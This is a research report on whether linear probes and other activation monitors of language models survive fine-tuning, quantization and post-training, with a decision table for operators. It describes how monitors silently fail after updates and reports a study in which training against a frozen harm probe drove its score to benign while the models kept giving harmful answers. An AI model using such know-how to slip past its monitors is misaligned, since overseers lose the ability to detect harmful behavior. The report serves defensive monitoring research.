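The first change looks like a severe collapse by both measures, but the feature is as readable as before. The second destroys the feature, and neither measure shows it. The first row would be the same if the other three directions had shrunk to a tenth of their size, provided the feature and its noise shrank together.

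Researchers have seen both kinds of error in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* deleted principal directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and counted the change as detectable once the CKA distance exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. CKA detected the change only after 97 percent of the directions were deleted, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent (chance is 50). The Procrustes distance passed its own threshold at about 85 percent, when the probe was still 70 percent accurate. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image network and found that, on average, CKA detected the change only after 99 percent of the directions were deleted. Two checkpoints of one run are usually more alike than two separate networks, so a tighter baseline would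 catch smaller changes.

Deleting the largest direction has the opposite effect. In synthetic data from *Geometric Stability* (2026), where the directions weaken in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, removing the first direction cut CKA to 0.273. By the formula above, keeping only the first would leave CKA at about 0.96.

CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes a simpler case in which moving one input's activation far enough brings CKA close to zero but leaves the classes as separable as before.

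### A chain of post-training stages

Developers now usually adapt a language model in several stages after its original training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, studied whether these stages gradually narrow the activations. In their main example, they took Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, through general instructions, mathematics, code, and safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. By default they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After each stage they ran the same set of 12,000 prompts and responses through the model. They also gave each checkpoint a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded its score, here called the future score:

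| Checkpoint | Effective rank (share of dimensions) | Anisotropy | CKA with base model | Score on target tasks | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 70.1 | 60.7 |

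Liu and colleagues say the target score rose at every stage, but it dipped slightly after the code stage. The dip doesn't undermine their main point, which is that the model got better at what it was learning while its activations became more concentrated and it learned new tasks less well.

Five successive checkpoints can't show that the concentration caused the slower learning, because anything that builds up over the stages would correlate with both. The link is more plausible because a short refresher on general instructions after the safety stage raised the effective rank from 0.58 to 0.64 and the future score from 60.7 to 65.2, even though it meant more training. But the refresher may also have helped with the new task directly.

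The study doesn't show that the model lost any particular feature. In a 1,500-dimensional space, an effective rank of 0.58 still corresponds to 870 dimensions, down from 1,110. Liu and colleagues list a frozen linear probe for distinguishing kinds of text, such as mathematics and code, among their measures, but they don't report its accuracy.

They also give a theoretical reason to expect slower learning. If a new task depends on a direction v in which the activations have variance σ_v², the number of examples needed to learn the task grows roughly as 1/σ_v², provided the noise doesn't shrink along with the useful variation.

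### Pretraining and the opposite result

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked the effective rank of OLMo and Pythia models, mainly in the last layer at the last token of each text. They found the same three phases in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. While the learning rate was still rising, the activations quickly collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold as the models learned which short sequences of words are common. After that it fell, while accuracy on factual questions rose sharply.

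A falling effective rank therefore accompanied both the models' worst output and some of their largest improvements. In the toy model that Li and colleagues use to explain the third phase, the rank falls because the largest direction grows faster than the next one, as in the first row of the four-direction example, so the weaker direction doesn't have to shrink.

They also tested how much a model's ability depends on the largest directions. Removing the top ten from Pythia-1B left its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions almost unchanged (0.849, compared with 0.838 before). Keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.225, no better than guessing among four answers. The much larger OLMo-2-7B scored 0.970 originally, 0.966 without its top ten directions and 0.155 with only those ten. The information the models needed for this task was mostly in the weaker directions, to which CKA is least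 sensitive.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on example answers raised the effective rank, as did training it on human preferences. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on example answers lowered it. Both used variances in the formula, but they studied different models and data, and Liu and colleagues measured many tokens in each text at every layer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the opposite results. Still, the results show that fine-tuning doesn't always change effective rank in the same direction.

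Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the rank in Li and colleagues' model. After 2,400 steps, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Its answers had evidently become less varied. But a model can stop using an approach that it still represents, so this isn't evidence that the activations had lost a feature. Li and colleagues didn't probe for named features at any stage, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

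### Nearly parallel activations that a probe can still read

*Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* tests whether information survives a whole-space collapse. The networks have three hidden layers of 300 units and learn to recognize handwritten digits by direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random weights. Early in training, the part of the error that all inputs share pushed many units toward their maximum or minimum, where they barely respond to differences between images. The activations in the top hidden layer became nearly parallel, and their variance across images fell to about 3 percent of its initial value.

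Even so, a new linear readout fitted by least squares identified 88.6 percent of unseen digits at the point of collapse, compared with 89.3 percent before training. The untrained network already passed on most of the information in the image, so the experiment shows that this information survived the collapse but does not show that learned features would survive it.

The fitting method made a large difference. When the researchers trained a readout by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, it reached 20.0 percent on the collapsed activations and 63.4 percent on the initial ones. The collapsed activations varied 5.9 times less. Smaller activations produce smaller weight updates, and each update then has less effect on the output. Together, these effects reduced the effective learning rate about 35-fold. After the researchers centered and rescaled the activations, the same training method reached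 80.1 percent on the collapsed activations and 82.9 percent on the initial ones.

A researcher who had refitted a probe by gradient descent without rescaling would have reported a large loss, almost none of it real. The same effect could contribute to the falling future scores in Liu and colleagues' study, since they also used a fixed training budget for new tasks. Whether it does is unknown, because they adapted the whole model rather than fitting a readout to fixed activations.

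### Collapse and recovery in speech models

*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "collapse" and "drift" differently again, and neither term refers to activations. "Collapse" is a sudden rise in the number of transcription errors, and "drift" is a slow decline in performance on the language the model handled before.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three speech recognition models on 250,000 recordings in five Chinese dialects and tested them on both the dialects and Mandarin. Each run lasted 391 updates and used one of three learning rates. At the middle rate of 0.0001, errors rose sharply in all three models within the first few updates. Two of them recovered quickly and learned the dialects, but remained worse at Mandarin than before fine-tuning. The third never recovered. At a rate of 0.001, all three failed and never recovered. During the temporary collapse,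 one model transcribed unrelated sentences as strings of the words for "today" and "only". The evaluation loss often barely reflected how badly recognition had deteriorated.

To locate the problem, they built hybrids that joined the first n layers of either the original model or a fine-tuned checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other. Near the peak of the collapse, many hybrids performed badly, and the layers with the worst mismatch varied across models and checkpoints. By the tenth update, when recognition was recovering, the two sets of layers generally worked together better. At the highest learning rate, no group of original layers consistently restored recognition.

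The temporary failures are unlikely to be large losses of information. Wang and colleagues froze the part of each model that processes sound, so the text decoder received the same information about a recording at every checkpoint. Performance on Mandarin also recovered within a few updates, although the training data contained only dialects. Some of what the model learned from dialect speech may have carried over to Mandarin, but such a fast recovery suggests that much of the original ability was still in the weights.

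The lasting decline in Mandarin is harder to interpret. To test whether the early collapse caused it, Wang and colleagues gave a second copy of the model a gentler start, first applying scaled-down updates from the ordinary run and then gradually switching to the copy's own updates. At the middle learning rate, this copy avoided the early peak in errors, but its Mandarin performance still declined later toward the same level, so the early collapse was not necessary for the later decline. The decoder might have lost features it needed for Mandarin, or it might still encode them but output the wrong characters. Probes for speech sounds or characters at several decoder layers could help distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not include any.

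### Where tests have found real losses

Researchers using refitted probes have found losses in several kinds of training. The losses are clearest when the objective rewards a model for discarding information, as Dingeto's reconstruction objective does, and when image networks train on long sequences of tasks. In those image networks, neither new probes nor linear maps fully recovered the old features. Losses in language models have usually been smaller, as with the bindings in the code-trained Olmo 3 model and some linguistic properties in fine-tuned BERT.

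In most of these cases, the new training gave the model little reason to keep the feature, and the training was either long or worked directly against keeping it. This fits the theory of Masip and colleagues. Brief fine-tuning usually leaves much more intact. For a broad property such as harmfulness, a sudden drop in an old probe's score after a routine update is therefore more likely to come from drift than from loss.

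That conclusion may not extend to features that nobody has probed. Researchers tend to choose properties that are common, easy to label and readable from the start, and there are many reasons a model would keep encoding those. A rare feature with little variance would be easier to overwrite, and its disappearance would hardly affect effective rank or CKA. Even among the features Duan tested, some detectors may have recovered much less than the median of 98 percent.

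The evidence is weakest for long chains of post-training, where one would most expect losses to build up. Liu and colleagues' experiment could test for these losses if, at each stage, they also refit probes on rescaled activations for a fixed list of common and rare features, at several layers and token positions. If probe accuracy held steady while the effective rank fell, the narrowing would be mostly a change in the shape of the representation. If accuracy fell first for the rare features, a stable score for harmfulness would be weak evidence that the model had kept its other features.

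## What to do when a monitor's score falls

When a monitor starts to fail after an update, its operator has to decide whether to keep, repair or retire it before researchers have settled how often fine-tuning destroys features. The operator can get this decision wrong in two ways.

An operator who mistakes drift for collapse may conclude that a danger has gone when only the detector has failed. Suppose a monitor for harmful requests raised 40 alarms a day before an update and raises 5 a day afterward. Users are probably still sending similar requests, so about 35 a day now go undetected. Similarly, if a probe for deceptive answers stops firing during safety training, a developer may credit the training with removing deception that the probe merely fails to detect.

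An operator who mistakes collapse for drift will try to repair a monitor for a feature the model no longer represents, and the repaired monitor may appear to work. If the operator sets its threshold to flag 1 percent of benign prompts, it will flag 1 percent of them whether or not the activations contain any information about harm. If they contain none, it will also flag only about 1 percent of harmful prompts, and the operator won't notice without testing it on labeled examples.

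### Twelve routine updates

Duan's study is the most systematic evidence on how often routine updates break monitors. It used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Besides the probes for harmful requests and personal information, one probe detected high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts, and another, called refusal-compliance, separated unsafe prompts from safe ones with similar wording. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data.

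Five of the twelve updates only quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Three added LoRA adapters trained on general instructions, safety, or the removal of personal information, and three more merged those adapters into the model's weights. The last trained a safety adapter on an already quantized model, a method called QLoRA. Three of the quantization methods weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases:

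| Type of update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan suggests that quantization does little harm because its designers aim to preserve the model's outputs, which also keeps the activations nearly the same. Fine-tuning has no such constraint. Almost exactly the same probes broke whether the adapter was kept separate or merged into the weights, so the cause was the change in the weights, not how the adapter was attached.

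The 2,520 cases are not independent. The five probes at each layer share most of their training data, so the cases cover only 504 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. The merged adapters also nearly duplicate the separate ones. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow as a result, but the difference between 2 percent and 43 percent is far too large for this to explain.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that ordinary probes became stale after a small amount of fine-tuning on refusals, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop. The paper tested anchored probes, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of example inputs. These similarities don't change when an update rotates the whole representation, as long as the operator reruns the examples through the new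 model. On Qwen2.5 7B, the best kind of anchored probe lost an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the update, and none of these probes became stale.

### Some monitors are much more fragile

The four monitors differed about as much as the updates did. These figures cover all twelve updates, and recall is the share of positive examples that a monitor catches:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
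|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% |

The 57 percent for personal information includes the quantized models, where only 16 of 840 cases had a large drop. Even if all 16 involved personal information, that monitor had a large drop in more than 80 percent of the fine-tuning cases. Duan suggests that the presence of personal details is a narrow property that lies along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Another possible explanation is that some of the adapters were trained specifically to change how the model handles personal information. The study didn't test either explanation.

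The refusal-compliance monitor kept working even after safety fine-tuning. Duan concludes that training can change a behavior without breaking the monitor for it. But this monitor's labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them, so the result shows only that the model still distinguished unsafe prompts from similar safe ones.

For high-stakes situations, a median drop of only 0.014 in AUC came with a median loss of 12 points of recall at a 1 percent false alarm rate. AUC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor in use has only one, which is usually strict. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1 percent rate allows only one or two false alarms.

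Duan also tried to predict which monitors would fail from information available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two groups of activations were. The comparison was a lookup table of average drops in similar cases. Performance was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes:

| What the predictor had not seen in training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
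|---|---|---|
| The specific update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| The whole type of update | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| The monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| The model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

An operator who could recheck only 30 percent of their monitors would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the trained predictor than with the alternatives. But the last row describes an operator with a new model, and there the advantage was smallest and missed the margin that Duan had set in advance. Anyone who kept the original labeled examples can also recheck a monitor with little work, by running them through the new model. Prediction is therefore most useful to someone with many monitors or few labels.

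### How complete the repairs were

Refitting the monitor recovered a median of 98.1 percent of the lost AUC in Duan's sample of 42 cases, but it requires labels. Duan also tested less demanding repairs in 216 cases covering three updates. In 105 of them, the monitor hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair. In the other 111, a realignment map fitted without labels was enough, so no case required a new threshold, a few new labels or full retraining.

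The standard for "repaired" was low, since a monitor only had to recover half of its lost AUC or exceed 0.70. One that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would count, although it had regained only a fifth of what it lost. The actual recoveries were much better. The personal information monitor, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The monitor for harmful requests returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best results obtained without labels for each update, so typical ones may have been somewhat lower.

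Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, trying a realignment map first, and retraining with labels only if the map fails. This order makes sense for an operator with many monitors on one layer, since one map can repair them all. However, the operator still needs labeled examples to check whether the repair worked. If they have enough to refit the probe, they might as well do that too, because comparing the refitted probe with the realigned one shows whether the map missed anything.

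### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A monitor can also fail while its AUC stays the same, as with the shifted mean in the background example. If benign scores are normally distributed and 1 percent of them set off the alarm, an update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases that share to 15 percent.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* applied frozen probes and thresholds to 16 public updates of language models. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. At one layer, the share of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts that the monitor flagged rose from 5 to 48 percent.

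A drop in alarms is more dangerous than a rise, because it looks like good news. Between two releases of the Mistral chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the monitor caught fell from 74 to 37 percent, though the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Across 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. Under Duan's criteria, which use only the AUC, none of these monitors would have counted as stale.

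The remedy is to run a saved set of benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the false alarm rate back to within 2 percent of its target on average in the nine comparisons where the study tested it. Realignment was less reliable. Maps fitted by penalized regression left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and rotations did so in 13. A 1 percent threshold depends on the few highest-scoring benign prompts, and a map that minimizes the average error may not reproduce those scores accurately. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset the threshold.

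A new threshold restores the false alarm rate but may not fully restore detection. After the Mistral base model became a chat model, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35 percent of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40 percent before the update, and 63 percent in another, down from 71 percent. The saved benign prompts also have to resemble what users currently send, or the false alarm rate will be right only for the saved set.

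### When the monitor's score is part of the training

Routine updates change a monitor's score by accident, whereas *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* studies deliberately training a model to lower the score. The experiments on harm used a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed and an early Mistral chat model that had never learned to refuse. Training aimed to lower the probe's score on each model's own answers, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

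With a frozen probe, the training loss fell to zero because the probe scored the answers as clearly benign. A developer watching only that probe would have concluded that the training had worked, but the models kept giving harmful answers. A judge rated how useful each answer would be to someone seeking harm, and the average stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitted probes separated harmful from benign text about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.90 for Llama (originally 0.89) and 0.88 for Mistral (unchanged).

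When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the models became much less harmful. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3 14B, the share of honest answers under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to up to 0.75 with a set of probes. The updated harm probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Newly trained probes still had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty.

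Refitted probes scored about the same on models that still gave harmful answers as on models that had mostly stopped. The researchers tested the probes on a fixed set of harmful and benign texts, and a model can represent the difference between those texts whether or not it writes harmful answers itself. A successful refit means that the monitor can work again, but only a test of the model's answers can show whether its behavior has improved.

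Even a low harm rating needs checking. The retrained models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. Instead, they often produced broken text, gave an answer with no usable content, or reinterpreted the request as something innocent, such as a recipe.

The paper argues that developers can train against probes and still monitor the model, as long as they keep updating the probes. The experiments covered three models and used attacks that weren't designed to get around the method. Once a probe's score has been used in training, it is no longer independent evidence of the model's behavior. Anyone auditing the model should use a probe that played no part in the training, fitted to examples from another source if possible.

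### Persona vectors and other fixed directions

Some monitors are supposed to register movement in the activations. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions that separate responses showing a trait, such as malice, from responses that don't. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the method, the researcher tracks how far the model moves along these directions during fine-tuning. If d is the direction and h̄ the average activation over a set of prompts, the reading at a checkpoint is

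Δs = (h̄_new − h̄_old)·d

Because the monitor's direction stays fixed, a change in its reading can have more than one cause. In the two-dimensional background example, suppose half of the prompts have the feature, so the average activation is (1, 0), and the monitor measures along the first axis. If training makes the feature present in every prompt, the average becomes (2, 0) and the reading rises by 1. The reading also rises by 1 if training adds (1, 0) to every activation without making the feature more common. If the feature becomes present in every prompt but its direction rotates to the second axis, the average becomes (0, 2) and the reading falls by 1, even though the feature is twice as common.

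One reason to use fixed directions anyway is that fine-tuning may mostly reuse the model's existing features. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Galichin and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses these features and doesn't create new ones. Even if the meaning of the directions has shifted somewhat, the readings can also predict behavior, as long as the researcher calibrates them against it.

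Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) took this second approach in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave dangerously in unrelated conversations. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they took readings along all seven directions on 115 neutral prompts. For each model, they trained a predictor to estimate the share of misaligned answers from these readings, and called a checkpoint dangerous if this share exceeded 6 percent.

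On three datasets that the predictors hadn't seen, the method missed 1.8 percent of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 percent of safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues also built a monitor from a single persona vector for "evil", which missed 3.7 percent and raised false alarms on 25.5 percent. They adapted the persona vector method themselves, so this result doesn't test everything Chen and Arditi's team proposed, but it suggests that one fixed direction responds to a lot of harmless change.

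In two of the four models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the readings in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but not as far. In another experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, the sensible answers moved the readings 72 percent as far as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 percent as high because the predictor used the pattern across all seven traits. Nghiem and colleagues caution against treating any single reading as a measure of its trait.

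The calibration becomes outdated too. On models fine-tuned by changing all the weights instead of adding adapters, the predictors still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold the monitor missed more than 21 percent of dangerous checkpoints. A predictor trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16 percent of them after calibration on that model's own data. For models that were misaligned before the fine-tuning began, even recalibration didn't produce a reliable monitor.

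To learn whether a direction still represents its trait, the researcher would have to extract it again from the later checkpoint and compare it with the original, using a split-half baseline to rule out noise. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their directions only once, so their results show that the readings predict misalignment but don't show which of the model's traits have changed.

### Training a model to stay readable

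Repairs can't bring back information that the model no longer encodes. Dingeto proposes preventing the loss with a method called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. During training, small linear classifiers called heads try to predict chosen facts about the text from the activations at one layer. The training loss is

L = L_text + w·L_heads

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_heads is the heads' error, and w sets how much that error counts. Training adjusts the model as well as the heads, so it rewards the model for keeping the chosen facts easy to read. The targets come from the text itself, which means that the model can't lower the heads' error by making the targets simpler.

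In the small story models, fresh probes could then read the chosen facts perfectly, and the loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.001 nats. Dingeto also continued training Pythia-160M with heads that predicted which of 64 chosen words had recently appeared. Fresh probes for these words reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The loss rose by 0.010 nats, an increase too small to distinguish from zero and equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 1 percent. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which lowers that probability by 13 to 18 percent.

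Low error in the heads can be misleading. With 512 rare words, one version of the heads lowered its error by always predicting that a word was absent, and separately trained probes found nothing new to read. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this. Dingeto therefore judges RECAP only by separately trained probes, and an operator should do the same.

The benefit also fades when ordinary training continues without the heads. After 250 steps, the average AUC of fresh probes for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84. After 2,000 steps it was 0.80, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the heads. Because new probes were trained at every checkpoint, the fall shows a loss of linearly readable information and not just drift. The loss was just as large when the new text came from the same source as the original training data.

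Using the heads on every tenth step prevented much of this. In another test, fresh probes had to identify which of the 64 words had appeared eight positions earlier. After 2,000 steps, they were correct 89 percent of the time when the heads had been used on every tenth step, and 17 percent of the time when they hadn't been used. Dingeto didn't measure how much this occasional use reduced ordinary performance. Restoring the information later would take substantial retraining, so someone who wants a monitor to keep working after fine-tuning has to include the heads in the fine-tuning.

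RECAP protects only what developers choose in advance. Probes for words that the heads had never predicted did no better than in an ordinary model. Readable information also need not affect what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behavior barely changed. The experiments used words and simple facts, which are easy to label from the text, so it is unknown whether the method would work for properties such as deception.

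### From test results to a decision

The table below is this report's synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a complete procedure. "Recovers" means a probe returns to its original score within measurement error. "Baseline" is the score a probe would reach on a model that never learned the feature. Entries in the ablation column apply when the researcher has located the feature again at the new checkpoint, unless otherwise noted.

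| Frozen probe | Realigned probe | Refitted probe | Ablation | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC holds, but the alarm rate changes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | The threshold is out of date | Set it again on benign examples, then measure detection on harmful ones |
| Falls | Recovers | Recovers | Output changes | Drift; the model still uses the feature | Use the realigned or refitted probe with a new threshold |
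| Falls | Fails | Recovers | Output changes | Drift that the map didn't capture | Use the refitted probe; fit the map again on texts that contain the feature |
| Falls | Recovers or fails | Recovers | No more damage than random removals | The feature survives; its use is undetermined | Keep the refitted monitor; remove larger sets and test other tasks |
| Falls | Recovers in part | Recovers in part | Any result | Part drift, part loss | Try other layers and positions; keep the monitor only if it still detects enough |
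| Falls | Fails | At baseline, even with more data and other layers, positions and probe types | Nothing located to remove | Loss, at the places tested | Retire the monitor, rely on other checks, and test behavior |
| Falls | Recovers | Fails | Any result | Undetermined, because a realigned probe is itself a linear probe | Give the refitted probe more examples and check the scoring |
| Falls | Fails | At baseline | Removing the old direction still changes the output | Undetermined | Look for a nonlinear encoding, and for other features along that direction |
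| Falls | Not run | Not run | Not run | Undetermined | Treat the monitor as out of service and refit it first |

Duan's monitors for personal information, which realignment restored almost completely, come closest to the second row. But Duan ran no ablations, so we don't know whether the updated models still used the information. This hardly matters for a monitor that only has to detect personal details in a prompt, but it matters more for a probe meant to reveal what a model is about to do, because the model could act on information the probe doesn't cover.

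Operators will rarely run all four tests. If they kept the original labeled examples, refitting is the best test to start with, since it separates most cases of drift from most cases of loss. Ablation takes the most work and seldom changes what should happen to the monitor, so they can leave it until they need to know whether the feature affects the model's behavior.

None of the verdicts in the table means that the model is safe. Even in the clearest case of loss, the model might still produce harmful answers, for example by using information at a layer that nobody probed. Until the operator has a verdict, they can delay the update or fall back on classifiers that read only the text of prompts and answers. These classifiers don't use the model's activations, so an update can affect them only by changing the text they judge.
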